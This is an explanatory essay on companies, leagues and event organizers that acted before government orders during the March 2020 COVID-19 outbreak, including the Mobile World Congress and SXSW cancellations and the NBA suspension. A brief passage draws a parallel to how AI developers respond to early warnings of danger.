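# Private organizations that acted before governments in March 2020, and what this suggests about AI warnings

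## What was known and what governments had ordered by mid-March 2020

In February and March 2020, as COVID-19 spread beyond China, many private organizations changed their operations before their governments required it. Exhibitors pulled out of trade shows, sports leagues suspended their seasons, large employers sent office staff home and universities stopped teaching in person. Millions of people also began to stay home without anyone ordering them to. An early mover is an organization that changed its conduct before a binding order required it to. Whether an early mover acted faster than the state in a given case depends on the day, the place, and the meanings of "government" and "ordered".

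### From Wuhan to the first stay-at-home orders

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, learned of the outbreak on December 31, 2019. According to its own timeline (WHO 2020), its office in China found a public notice from the Wuhan health commission about cases of "viral pneumonia". Three weeks later, the United States had confirmed its first case, and WHO's regional office was saying publicly that the virus passed from person to person. On January 22 and 23, a committee of 15 independent experts met to advise WHO's director-general on whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The members split evenly. Several thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision with no intermediate level of warning.

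China locked down Wuhan on January 23, without waiting for the WHO committee to change its advice. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) dates the wider lockdown of Hubei province to January 23–24. The committee changed its advice when it met again a week later, and the director-general declared the emergency on January 30. By then, 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 cases and no deaths. *Coronavirus*, a comment by Clift (2020) for the think tank Chatham House, explains that such an emergency is the highest alert WHO is obliged to declare.

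In February the agency kept issuing advice, including February 14 guidelines for organizers of mass gatherings. Outside Asia, residents of most countries faced few new restrictions. Italy was the main exception in Europe. It locked down some northern towns around February 22 and the whole country on March 9, when it had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths.

The first reported American death came on February 29, in Washington State. The CDC (2020), the US public health agency, said that the country's health system had detected 22 cases and that most people faced little immediate risk of exposure. Officials in Washington State later identified earlier deaths, the first of them on February 24, as The Daily Herald reported in *Officials*, but companies and leagues could not have known about those deaths that weekend.

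On March 11, WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, citing both the spread of the disease and "alarming levels of inaction." It had already issued its highest formal alert six weeks earlier. In a wire report two years later, Millard (2022) described WHO officials' frustration that the world had reacted to the word "pandemic" and not to the January emergency.

President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13. On March 15 Puerto Rico became the first US state or territory to issue a stay-at-home order, which requires people to remain at home except for essential trips. On March 16 the White House published guidelines titled "15 Days to Slow the Spread", and five counties around San Francisco issued stay-at-home orders. California became the first state to issue one on March 19. On March 16 the British government asked people to keep their distance from one another, and from March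 23 it required them to stay at home.

### Advice, declarations and orders

Official advice is a public recommendation that nobody is obliged to follow. The White House guidelines were advice, and so were the British restrictions of March 16. A binding order is a rule that people or organizations must obey, such as a ban on large gatherings or an order to close restaurants. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, a study for the CDC by Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, classifies an American order as mandatory if people "shall" or "must" stay home, and as advisory if people "should" stay home or the state merely urged them to. Between March and May, 42 states and territories issued a mandatory stay-at-home order. Eight only advised staying home, and six did neither.

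By itself, an emergency declaration restricts almost nobody, though it is easy to mistake for a binding order. Washington's governor declared a state of emergency on February 29, the day of the first reported death. According to the Washington Governor's Office's announcement, *Inslee issues COVID-19 emergency proclamation*, state agencies were to use all necessary resources, and the governor could call on the National Guard. The office only advised everyone else to wash their hands, clean surfaces and stay home when sick.

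The two national emergency declarations of March 13 also did not close any business or order anyone to stay home. *Proclamation 9994* (Trump, 2020) let the health secretary waive certain rules of the public health insurance programs and of medical privacy law. The other declaration, made under a disaster-relief statute, opened federal aid for protective measures to every state and territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19*. By then the federal government had imposed binding rules at the border, barring most foreigners who had recently been in China, Iran or much of Europe, but these rules did not govern what American employers and universities did with their own employees and students.

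The gap between declaring an emergency and ordering people to do something was wide. Cronin and Evans (2020), in *Private Precaution and Public Restrictions*, two economists at Notre Dame, worked out day by day what share of Americans lived under each kind of official act:

- Emergency declarations covered 5% of the population on March 3 and 100% on March 16.
- School closures covered 10% on March 12, half the population three days later and 99% by March 22.
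- Statewide bans on restaurant dining, on gatherings of more than 50 and on entertainment venues each covered over 90% by March 23.
- Stay-at-home orders by states or counties covered nobody on March 15, 50% by March 24 and 80% by March 29. About 4% of Americans never came under one.

In counties that ever had a stay-at-home order, it came on average almost 16 days after the emergency declaration. The school figures are a little high because Cronin and Evans counted a county as closed once one public school there had shut. They also compiled their dates from several public lists that did not always agree, so these shares are not reliable to the exact day. The order of events is not in doubt. In mid-March, nearly every American lived under a declared emergency and almost none under an order to stay home. Phone-location data show that many people were already making fewer trips.

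### Which government?

In the United States, states hold most of the power to order closures, and many left early decisions to counties, cities and school districts. *Timing of Community Mitigation and Changes in Reported COVID-19 and Community Mobility* (Lasry, Kidder and colleagues, 2020), written for the CDC, lists the mandatory measures in four metropolitan areas. The dates below are when officials issued the first measure of each kind; some orders took effect a few days later.

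| | Seattle area | San Francisco area | New York City | New Orleans area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declaration | February 29 (state) | February 25 (San Francisco) | March 7 (state) | March 11 (state and Orleans Parish) |
| Limit on gatherings | March 11 (state and local) | March 11 (state and San Francisco) | March 12 (state) | March 13 (state) |
| Order closing schools | March 12 (state) | March 13 (Marin and San Mateo counties) | March 15 (city) | March 13 (state) |
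| Stay-at-home order | March 23 (state) | March 16 (five counties) | March 20 (state and city) | March 20 (city) |

San Francisco residents were therefore under a stay-at-home order a week before Seattle residents, although Seattle had reported a death earlier. The first limits on gatherings were also loose. San Francisco's applied to crowds of 1,000 or more and New York's to 500 or more, so they did not affect most offices, shops and lecture halls.

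Local governments often adopted the strictest measures before their states did. Of the 428 county stay-at-home orders that Cronin and Evans found, 294 came before the state's own. Only 9% of American counties issued an order before their state, but they were mostly large and held roughly 30% of the population. Schools in another 485 counties closed before the state required it. States usually declared emergencies first, and only 22 of 865 local declarations preceded the state's. Lasry and colleagues note that school districts around Seattle chose to begin closing on March 11, a day before the state ordered it. A claim that a company acted before the government is therefore unclear unless it specifies which government, since a firm in Oakland could act three days before California but at the same time as its county.

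### Why a few days mattered

Differences of three days or a week, which would be trivial in most policy fields, mattered here because infections were growing exponentially. If cases double every $T$ days, after $t$ days there are $2^{t/T}$ times as many as at the start.

Pellis and colleagues estimate that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days in March 2020, before strong measures took hold, with doubling times in individual countries ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days. At a doubling time of 3 days, a week's delay means about five times as many cases ($2^{7/3}\approx 5$). On March 15, no U.S. state or county had a stay-at-home order, and on March 24, half of Americans were under one. Unchecked growth over those nine days would multiply cases by $2^{9/3}=8$, or by about 4 at the slowest of the European rates and 17 at the fastest.

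The American figures were similar. In *Association of Mobile Phone Location Data Indications of Travel and Stay-at-Home Mandates*, confirmed cases in the median state doubled every 2.6 days before its stay-at-home order. Confirmed cases can grow faster than infections when testing expands. The American count rose from 22 on February 29 to 1,645 on March 12, a doubling time of under two days, but part of that rise must have come from laboratories catching up with existing infections. Pellis and colleagues checked their estimate against Italian admissions to hospitals and intensive care, which depend much less on who gets tested. Those admissions doubled every 2 to 3 days, so 3 days looks like a fair figure.

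A second difficulty was that the data lagged behind infections. A person who caught the virus took several days to develop symptoms and several more to become ill enough for hospital. Pellis and colleagues found that these delays added up to at least 9 days in nearly all the data they examined, enough time for the epidemic to double about three times. On March 13 the British government told people with symptoms to isolate themselves. For the next nine days the daily count kept climbing at the old rate, to about eight times its starting level. An official who waited to see whether one measure had worked before ordering the next let the epidemic grow by another factor of eight.

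Official advisers also underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. Early estimates from China, which dominated the published literature, put the doubling time at around 6 or 7 days. In a March 18 paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the chief medical officer told the prime minister that London's intensive care beds would be full in 15 days. London had 800 such beds, a little over 100 of them occupied, and the paper used a doubling time of 5 to 6 days. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, which gives the paper's figure of 15 days if each takes five days. With a doubling time of three days, the beds would be full in nine. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later concluded, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), that the compulsory lockdown should have come a week earlier.

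This calculation applies to measures that reach a whole population, so it doesn't mean that a single early mover prevented an eightfold rise. A company that closes its offices six days early removes only the contacts among its own staff and visitors, which may be many or few.

### Three senses of acting ahead

"Ahead of government" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in how much foresight they required.

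The loosest standard for acting before governments is acting before a binding order. A New York firm that closed its offices on March 17 meets it, because the stay-at-home order came three days later. But the White House had published its guidelines on March 16, so the firm was doing roughly what the authorities had already asked for. By mid-March, an organization could meet this standard just by acting on the news.

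Acting before official advice means cancelling or closing before any health authority responsible for the place has recommended it. This is harder to do. It is also harder to establish afterward, because federal, state and county agencies were all giving advice and revising it from day to day, and the organization may have spoken privately with any of them.

In the most demanding sense, acting before governments means acting against official advice. An organization does this when it cancels an event or closes after the authorities have said that the event can go ahead or that closing is unnecessary. A case counts only if there is a dated official recommendation contrary to what the organization did, and reassurance alone is not enough. The CDC's statement on February 29 that most people faced little immediate risk might have made a cancellation that weekend look excessive, but the agency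 had not advised anyone to carry on as normal.

All three senses compare the organization with its own governments. China had locked down Wuhan 53 days before the San Francisco counties issued their orders, and Italy had locked down nationwide a week before them. An American employer that acted in early March had therefore seen what two foreign governments thought the virus required.

People ask the same question about AI because the companies that build the most capable systems are often the first to see evidence of danger in their own tests and incidents, and few binding rules, most of them recent, govern how they must respond. How much government delay matters depends partly on whether these companies can be relied on to act early. If they can't, it may matter as much as it did in March 2020.

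## Mobile World Congress and South by Southwest: two cancelled gatherings

Mobile World Congress is the mobile phone industry's main annual trade show. The GSMA, a trade body of more than 750 network operators and nearly 400 other companies, has held it in Barcelona since 2006. It normally drew more than 100,000 people, including 5,000 to 6,000 from China. The 2020 show was due to open on February 24, but the companies stopped it even though health officials saw no reason to. South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas, was due to open on March 13. Its organizer wanted to go ahead, but the city cancelled it.

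### Eight days in Barcelona

According to Gizmodo Australia, the Chinese manufacturer ZTE was the first to change its plans. It cancelled its press conference, mainly because of travel and visa delays, but still meant to attend. The Korean electronics company LG then pulled out altogether, saying it did not want to expose hundreds of employees to international travel. Trusted Reviews (2020) dates LG's announcement to February 4 and Verdict (2020) to February 5. That week the GSMA was still reporting "minimal impact on the event thus far", as quoted in MacSurfer's *MWC organizers cancel show as big companies bail on coronavirus fears* (2020) after the cancellation.

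On Friday, February 7, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Swedish network supplier Ericsson withdrew. Ericsson was a major exhibitor, and the GSMA (2020) conceded that its absence would have some impact, but said the show would proceed as planned, with twice the usual medical support, a no-handshake policy and a routine for changing speakers' microphones. The GSMA also barred visitors from Hubei and required anyone who had been in China to have left at least two weeks before the show.

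These measures did not stop the withdrawals. Verdict's running list has one withdrawal on February 5, two on February 7, at least eleven on Monday, February 10, and at least a dozen the next day. Amazon, Sony, Intel and the Japanese operator NTT Docomo had withdrawn by Monday night. AT&T, Facebook and Cisco followed on Tuesday, although Cisco had earlier said it would attend. Nokia, BT, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom withdrew on Wednesday, February 12. According to The Diplomat in Spain (2020), the GSMA called an emergency board meeting that day and at first announced that the show would go ahead for the time being, but cancelled it after the long meeting. Huawei, the largest Chinese exhibitor, still planned to attend and had told at-risk staff to isolate themselves in advance.

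Officials still considered a cancellation unnecessary. On the day of the cancellation, the Catalan health chief, Alba Vergés, said there was no reason to cancel any event in Barcelona (The Business Standard, *Spanish health authorities say no reason to cancel Mobile World Congress*). Spain's health minister, Salvador Illa, said much the same. A WHO spokesman told Rubio, Busvine and Rosemain (2020), reporting for Reuters, that there was no evidence of community spread outside China and that the agency was therefore not asking anyone to cancel large gatherings. The Spanish government repeated its position on February 13, stating in La Moncloa's *Government sympathises with those affected and considers that cancellation of Mobile World* (2020) that Spain had two confirmed cases, both infected abroad, and that the risk was low.

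The Barcelona cancellation is therefore the clearest case of acting against official advice among the early movers of 2020, although the GSMA may have had official advice on both sides and followed the more cautious. Its marketing chief, Stephanie Lynch-Habib, told Pressman (2020), in *'There will be MWC in Barcelona next year'*, that recent advice from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's public health agency, had partly swayed the group. Lynch-Habib said the agency had warned that large events could help the outbreak spread. The ECDC only advises, and the authorities with power over the venue were telling the GSMA to go ahead.

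### Why the withdrawals sped up

Companies go to a trade show to meet other companies, so each withdrawal made the show less valuable to those that remained. AnandTech's *Mobile World Congress 2020 Cancelled* (2020) pointed out that without several of the major companies, the event would have lost much of its value to attendees.

Suppose, for example, that five companies plan to exhibit, and each gains 1 unit from every other company that comes. A full show is then worth 4 to each of them. Attending costs them 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 units, counting the risk to staff, so only the first company would skip a full show. Once it leaves, the show is worth 3 to each of the others, so the company whose cost is 3.5 leaves too. The value then falls to 2, the third company leaves, and so on until none remain, even though four of the five would have attended a full show.

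In Barcelona, attending probably also became harder to justify after a dozen competitors had said they were protecting their employees. Some companies seem to have simply copied others. BT's statement of February 12 repeats AT&T's from the day before almost word for word, including the phrase "careful discussions and planning." The more than 40 names on Verdict's list therefore can't count as 40 independent judgments about the virus. A few early decisions, especially LG's and Ericsson's, may have been enough to prompt the rest.

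The GSMA's chief executive, John Hoffman, seems to have understood this. The board considered postponing the show or running a smaller one, but Hoffman thought companies would have cancelled on the smaller version too, according to *La cancelación del Mobile abre una batalla legal por las indemnizaciones* (Trindade and del Castillo, 2020), the main article in a set of reports in the Spanish business daily Expansión. On February 13 the security company Fortinet also called off a meeting of 3,000 delegates in Barcelona, directly because of the GSMA's decision.

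### Insurance, liability and the GSMA's motive

Event insurance gave the GSMA a reason to wait for an official order to cancel. Before the cancellation, a specialist at the broker Marsh JLT told Reuters that without a ban, "I cannot see the market paying out". Willis Towers Watson, the broker for the GSMA's policy, said afterward that an official body had to order or at least recommend a cancellation. The policy was worth €120 million and, according to Expansión, did not cover pandemics, so the insurers might not have paid even with an order.

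The Business Standard described behind-the-scenes pressure on the Spanish authorities to declare Mobile World Congress a public health risk, which could have triggered a payout. The national, Catalan and city governments had agreed that any cancellation would have to come from the GSMA. They did not want Spain to look unsafe, and lawyers quoted in Expansión thought that a government that banned the show without objective grounds might have been liable for the losses.

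The GSMA insisted that it had not cancelled because of money. *Decision to cancel MWC 2020 "not based on money"* (Tomàs White, 2020) reports that at the press conference on February 13 its leaders cited health and safety, and Lynch-Habib called financial considerations the last reason. In support of this claim, the GSMA gave up its best chance of an insurance payment by cancelling without an order. But its announcement the day before had described a "safe and healthy environment in Barcelona" and blamed global concern, travel worries and "other circumstances" (GSMA, 2020). Five days before that announcement, the GSMA had thought its precautions sufficient. Little had changed in Spain since then, but exhibitors had withdrawn. Health probably did decide the matter, but mostly through the exhibitors' fears rather than the GSMA's own assessment of the danger. By February 12 a half-empty show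 would have been expensive too, so the decision to cancel reveals little about how the GSMA weighed health against money.

The financial stakes were much smaller for the exhibitors. Rubio, Ponzo and colleagues (2020) reported that the standard insurance the GSMA arranged for them was no help. At first the GSMA also refused refunds, telling one exhibitor that the situation was "unprecedented and uninsurable", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *It's official* (2020). It later offered larger clients either half their fees in cash, up to £150,000, or credits worth 125% of their fees toward future shows. Companies that had withdrawn before the cancellation, including Amazon, Facebook, BT and Vodafone, could take only the credits, according to City A.M.'s *MWC to offer refunds after conference scrapped due to coronavirus* (2020). Leaving early therefore cost a company at most the option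 of £150,000 in cash, a very small sum for Amazon.

### Did the exhibitors know more than the officials?

Nothing in the companies' statements suggests that they had information others lacked. Several said they were following the same WHO announcements as everyone else. CommScope, which makes network infrastructure, said that the likelihood of catching the virus was low, but that it would not risk its employees' health or the disruption a quarantine would cause to its business.

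Sony and Intel pulled out of Barcelona but still took part in ISE, an audiovisual trade fair that opened in Amsterdam on February 11. LG stayed away from both. ISE had more than 1,300 exhibitors, 230 of them Chinese, and about 60,000 visitors. The Diplomat in Spain's sources said that Barcelona's precautions were, if anything, stricter. Different divisions may have made these decisions, and Barcelona was a bigger event, scheduled for two weeks later in a growing epidemic. But a company that privately knew international trade fairs were dangerous would be unlikely to have gone to Amsterdam.

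The exhibitors did have less to lose by staying away than Barcelona had from a cancellation. Sony moved its announcements to a video stream and Nokia planned its own events, while Barcelona stood to lose about €500 million in business and 14,000 temporary jobs. If an employee had caught the virus at the show, the employer would have borne much of the blame. Lawyers told Expansión that the consequences for any company would have been devastating, however unlikely the infection. An employer in that position can rationally withdraw on much weaker evidence than a health ministry needs to close an industry's main event.

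The exhibitors also focused on a more important risk than the officials did, that of bringing together visitors from some 200 countries. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, called it irresponsible to take that risk. Officials kept pointing out that Spain was safe, and with two known cases it seemed to be. Reuters was already reporting that people without symptoms could pass on the virus, and the temperature checks planned for the entrances would have missed them. Italy locked down its first northern towns about two days before the show would have opened. In hindsight the exhibitors were right, though they had no better information than the officials.

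### Austin: the city cancels

Three weeks later, companies began withdrawing from SXSW as well. The festival's conference had drawn 73,716 people in 2019, nearly 20,000 of them from abroad (Insurance Journal, 2020). Twitter dropped out on March 1, when it suspended all non-critical business travel, and Facebook followed on March 2 (Fox 7 Austin, *List of companies, speakers that have pulled out of SXSW*, 2020). Apple and Netflix left on March 4. More than 50,000 people signed a petition to cancel the festival.

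The organizer said, accurately, that it was going ahead on the recommendations of Austin Public Health, the local health department. As late as March 4, the department maintained that there was no evidence that closing SXSW would make the community safer. Two days later the mayor, Steve Adler, ordered the festival cancelled on the recommendation of a panel of 13 medical professionals. The Texas Tribune (2020) reported 17 cases in Texas that day, all contracted overseas and none in Austin.

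*Inside the situation room* (Plohetski, 2020), an account for the Austin American-Statesman, shows how quickly the city's position changed. Earlier that week, Adler and Sarah Eckhardt, the county's chief elected official, had told their staffs to draft disaster declarations in case they needed the legal power to cancel the festival. Officials and organizers were still discussing precautions such as half-empty conference rooms and fever checks at every entrance. On Friday morning, March 6, Eckhardt left Adler a message offering full support if he wanted to cancel. By 1:30 p.m. they were on a call with the city's health authority, Mark Escott, and they soon agreed to cancel. Escott said the precautions might have worked with months to prepare. New cases near Houston and the panel's worries about travelers also influenced the decision. In *One Year Later* (Diaz and Brisbin, 2021), Adler said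 that 5,000 to 6,000 people had been due to come from Seattle, which then had the country's largest known outbreak.

Austin's emergency declaration, unlike most that month, came with a binding order. It cancelled SXSW and let officials stop other events of more than 2,500 people unless the organizers showed they had reduced the risk. The order came five days before Seattle and San Francisco first limited gatherings. Apple, Facebook and Twitter acted only a few days before the city, which acted well before the organizer would have.

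SXSW may have left the decision to the city because of insurance. The day before the city's order, Variety, an entertainment trade paper, suggested that the festival had a better chance of an insurance payment if the city cancelled it. Promoters generally are better placed when a government forces them to cancel, but SXSW's policy covered neither disease outbreaks nor a declared local disaster, two of the festival's founders told Curtin (2020), in *SXSW Cancellation Not Covered by Insurance*, for the Austin Chronicle. One of them, Nick Barbaro, also published the Chronicle, so the source was not independent, but later events support the account. Three days after the order, SXSW laid off about 50 people, a third of its staff. Its chief executive, Roland Swenson, later said in an interview quoted by The Texas Tribune (2020) that SXSW had shown the policy to all kinds of people and none of them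 had pointed out the "big hole" in it. Cover for epidemics was available at extra cost.

Without insurance, SXSW faced a certain loss if it cancelled, one that might put it out of business, while waiting left a chance that the festival would go ahead. SXSW depended on one event a year and had already spent much of the money. It told ticket holders that it could not afford refunds, and its terms ruled out refunds under any circumstances. Two ticket holders sued anyway, and the settlement cost SXSW more than $1 million, according to *SXSW, L.L.C. versus Federal Insurance Company* (Oldham, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion in a later dispute over who should pay for the settlement. The health department's advice also gave the organizer a respectable reason to carry on.

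The withdrawals probably also did less damage in Austin. Mobile World Congress lost much of its purpose without Ericsson, Nokia and Vodafone, but South by Southwest still had its bands, its films and thousands of people with non-refundable passes after Facebook withdrew. In Pollstar's *One Year Later… March 6, 2020* (2021), James Minor, who ran the music festival, said the city's decision had "floored" him, though by then he thought it had been right.

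## The NBA and other sports leagues suspend their seasons

The National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's top basketball league, suspended its season on March 11, five days after Austin cancelled South by Southwest. It announced the suspension at 9:32 p.m. Eastern time, less than two hours after learning that one of its players had the virus. No government had ordered it to stop. Most of the other big North American leagues stopped the next day.

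The NBA is probably the best-known early mover of March 2020, but others acted before it suspended its season. A college league had already called off its basketball tournaments, and earlier on March 11 San Francisco had told the local NBA team that it could not admit fans.

### Six weeks of preparation

The NBA's commissioner, Adam Silver, heard about the virus in January from staff in the league's China offices. *'He's got it'*, an oral history for the sports broadcaster ESPN (Holmes and MacMahon, 2025), reports that Silver decided to close those offices on January 23, the day China locked down Wuhan.

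Six days later, at a game in Brooklyn, Silver ran into David Ho, a Columbia University virologist who had advised the league on HIV in the early 1990s. Ho had also advised the Chinese and Hong Kong governments during the SARS outbreak of 2002, and specialists there had told him about the new virus around Christmas. Ho didn't know how dangerous it was, but he reasoned that China would not lock down a city of 11 million people over a minor threat. He also pointed out to Silver that the restaurants in Chinatown were empty. The next morning, the day WHO declared its emergency, Silver asked Ho to consult for the league.

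Most of this information was public. The Wuhan lockdown was on the news everywhere, and any New Yorker could have walked past the restaurants. The league's staff in China and an expert adviser got its managers to take this information seriously several weeks before most American organizations did.

The NBA sent its first memo to team managers, doctors and trainers on January 31, when the United States had six known cases, and gave ordinary advice about hygiene. It sent three more between February 24 and 29. In the last, it told teams to consult infectious disease specialists, prepare to check temperatures and talk to local medical centers about testing. In early March the league recommended fist bumps instead of high-fives, and on March 6 it told teams to prepare for playing without fans.

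Meanwhile, teams kept playing in front of full crowds. On March 9, Utah Jazz center Rudy Gobert ended a press conference by playfully touching the reporters' microphones to show that he wasn't especially worried about the virus.

### What the union and the owners had agreed

At 1 p.m. on March 11, Michele Roberts, who led the players' union, met Silver at the league's headquarters in New York to demand that the league stop playing if any player tested positive. In the oral history that BarDown reprinted, Roberts recalls that Silver agreed at once, but Silver recalls no such specific agreement and says that a shutdown after one positive test "was not automatic."

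Silver's version fits better with what happened that evening, when the owner of the home team had to ask the commissioner what to do. But the union's position mattered whether or not Silver had accepted it. Roberts says that if the league had resisted, she would probably have recommended that the players refuse to play.

At 4:30 p.m. Silver held a conference call with the owners of all 30 teams. Most of them were leaning toward playing in empty arenas, according to Associated Press' *NBA suspends season until further notice over coronavirus* (2020). They also discussed a two-week break, an idea Silver had raised with Roberts, partly because the league might have had to schedule games around the different rules that counties and states were discussing. The call ended without a decision on what to do if a player tested positive, though a doctor had tested Gobert by then.

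### From the test to the suspension

Gobert had felt ill on the flight to Oklahoma City the night before and had a fever with chills at the hotel. Oklahoma had few COVID-19 tests, and the Jazz needed a medical reason to get one. A local doctor therefore tested for influenza and strep throat first, then for a panel of 20 respiratory viruses. All the results were negative by 10 a.m. on March 11, and state health officials approved a COVID-19 test, which took place at about 2 p.m. The evening then went as follows, in Eastern time:

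- **6:30 p.m.** The arena in Oklahoma City opens its doors. Ten minutes later, with no result yet, the Jazz announce that Gobert will not play.
- **7:50 p.m.** Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, who happens to be at the game, takes a call from the state's health director and learns that the test is positive. The Jazz staff hear three minutes later.
- **7:55 p.m.** Clay Bennett, the owner of the Oklahoma City Thunder, calls Silver with Stitt standing beside him. Silver decides to call off the game.
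- **8:10 p.m.** A member of the Thunder's medical staff runs onto the court, moments before the game is due to start, to stop the referees. The teams return to their locker rooms.
- **8:37 p.m.** The announcer tells a crowd of 18,203 that the game is off and that they are all safe. Staff empty the building in under 20 minutes.
- **9:32 p.m.** The NBA announces that it will suspend play after that night's games "until further notice."

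Stitt's presence makes this an unusually clear case of a private body deciding first. The governor had the result before the league did, but according to Silver, Bennett said the two of them wanted to know the league's decision. In Axios' *NBA commissioner Adam Silver's 11th-hour choice on COVID suspension* (2021), Silver also recalled asking the Oklahoma City health authorities whether they had ordered the arena to shut, which they had not yet done. Silver concluded there was no time to deliberate or call a board meeting, and used his own authority as commissioner to suspend the season.

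The suspension did not stop all play immediately. Games in Atlanta, Miami and Dallas continued to the end because nobody had suggested halting them. The last game of the night, in Sacramento, had not begun when the league cancelled it about an hour after announcing the suspension, citing a referee who had worked a Jazz game that week. Some of the visiting players had already decided not to play. Silver told Axios that the referee's situation had made it clear that the season had to be suspended, which doesn't quite match the order of the announcements.

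The league responded quickly because it had spent six weeks preparing. The team doctors, the league's medical director, its lawyers and its commissioner were already in touch about Gobert, and the owners had discussed a break that afternoon. But despite this preparation the league was still playing, and without the positive test it would probably have moved to empty arenas within days. The timing of the suspension depended on Gobert getting a scarce test, which he might easily not have got, and on the result arriving about 15 minutes before the game. The virus was almost certainly in the league already, and by the next morning a second Jazz player, Donovan Mitchell, had tested positive.

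A known case gave the league a practical reason to suspend all games. Beck (2020) explained in *The NBA Made the Only Move It Could*, a Bleacher Report column, that one infected player meant quarantining his team, then its latest opponent, then that opponent's latest opponents. NBA teams played roughly every other day. If every game could pass the infection between teams, the number of exposed teams could double with each round of games, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and reach all 30 after about ten days. This is an upper limit, since exposed teams would sometimes have played one another, but it shows why suspending only the Jazz would not have worked for long.

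### Was the league first?

Earlier, on March 5, the health department of Santa Clara County, California, which includes San Jose, had recommended postponing or cancelling large gatherings. The San Jose Sharks of the National Hockey League (NHL) played at home that night anyway. KTVU's *Santa Clara County health officials warn people to stay away* reported an official attendance of 14,517, close to what the team had expected. The Sharks hosted three home games in all after the recommendation, and their president was still defending that choice at the end of the month (Schuster, 2020, *Sharks President Defends Playing Games Amid COVID-19 Concerns*).

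The Associated Press (2020) reported that the county banned gatherings of 1,000 people or more on March 9, hours after announcing its first death. Police could enforce the ban. Local News Matters wrote that it might be the first of its kind in the country, although Austin had restricted events of more than 2,500 people on March 6. The Sharks' arena, the SAP Center (2020), announced that evening that it would comply. The Sharks and the organizers of a self-help seminar due at the arena had received the same advice, but only the seminar's organizers acted before the ban, postponing their event by noon.

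Around noon on March 11, Rick Welts, the president of the Golden State Warriors, asked San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, to let the team play one more home game with fans. Breed refused. The city was about to ban gatherings of more than 1,000 people, and the Warriors agreed to play the following night in an empty arena. In this case, a local government forced an NBA team to keep its fans out.

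On March 11, Washington, D.C.'s health department recommended, but did not order, that organizers postpone or cancel non-essential gatherings of 1,000 or more people through the end of the month (DC Health (2020)). The company that owns the Washington Wizards and the Washington Capitals hockey team responded that games would remain open to spectators "at the current direction of the NBA and NHL" (Monumental Sports & Entertainment (2020)). Beck described this as defying the local government's pleas.

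The owner, Ted Leonsis, gave a different account the next day. Russian Machine Never Breaks' *Capitals games to go on as scheduled* (2020) reproduces his statement that the company had "strongly advocated" for playing without fans, but the leagues had decided to continue because a recommendation was not a ban. Leonsis added on Ted's Blog that teams could not make such decisions alone, and that a city could overrule the leagues only with a binding order. The season had stopped by then, so Leonsis had a reason to blame others, but the company's statement from the day before had also said that the leagues were directing it. The city's message was not entirely clear either, as WUSA9 reported that the mayor, Muriel Bowser, said she was not recommending the cancellation of major sporting events at that time.

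National advice was also stricter than the NBA's policy. The Ivy League, a group of eight universities including Harvard and Yale, had just cancelled its basketball tournaments. At a congressional committee hearing on the morning of March 11, a congressman asked Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, whether the NBA was underreacting or the Ivy League was overreacting. Fauci said there should not be large crowds, even if that meant NBA games without an audience.

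The NBA therefore acted before a binding order in Oklahoma and most other places where it played, but only after health officials had advised against crowds. Fauci had recommended games without spectators, but the league went further and suspended the games themselves. It did so in every city at once, while governments were still setting limits county by county.

### The other leagues follow

On March 12 the NHL and Major League Soccer suspended their seasons, and Major League Baseball cancelled its preseason games and delayed the start of its season. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, cancelled its men's and women's basketball tournaments. The day before, it was still planning to hold them with only a few family members watching.

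The NHL had a direct medical reason to follow the NBA. Basketball and hockey teams shared arenas in several cities, including Washington, and the leagues had already issued joint rules limiting access to locker rooms. Baseball and soccer players had less contact with basketball players, and the NBA's example probably influenced those leagues' decisions more. A league that kept playing on March 12 would have had to explain to its players why they needed less protection than NBA players. The effect reached beyond sport. The event manager at the Oklahoma City arena remembers that the singer Cher and the Harlem Globetrotters, an exhibition basketball team, both cancelled their appearances there within an hour of the evacuation.

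The other leagues' decisions, like those of the exhibitors in Barcelona, can't count as separate assessments of the virus. The leagues had new evidence that a professional athlete could bring the infection to an arena, but the NBA had also just spared them the embarrassment of going first.

### England and Italy

English football stopped in a similar way two days after the NBA. Mikel Arteta, the manager of the London club Arsenal, developed symptoms, and Arsenal told the Premier League, the top English division, that the team could not travel to its weekend match. Delaney recounts in *American money and Premier League power*, a retrospective for The Independent, that the small club Accrington Stanley became concerned about its own upcoming match at Portsmouth, where Arsenal had recently played, and that officials throughout the sport came to expect many clubs to refuse to play. A Chelsea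 player then tested positive as well, and on March 13 the football authorities postponed their competitions.

The British government had not banned any gatherings, and the Cheltenham Festival, a large horse-racing meeting, was finishing that day. Delaney reports that as late as Thursday, March 12, ministers wanted football to continue. But that same day, after an emergency meeting, officials phoned the football authorities to say they might have "misread" the situation on full stadiums. Delaney's dates are slightly inconsistent, since he places this meeting on the day of an Arsenal match played two weeks earlier. If his account is broadly right, English football came close to acting against official advice, but the government had begun to change its mind before the leagues announced anything. It did not ask the public to avoid unnecessary contact until March 16.

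In Italy, the government acted first. It restricted matches to empty stadiums on March 4 and suspended all sport on March 9 as part of the national lockdown. Italian clubs had less chance to act early because Italy's outbreak was larger and its government responded sooner. UEFA, which runs the European competitions, waited until March 17 to suspend its matches, after most national leagues had stopped.

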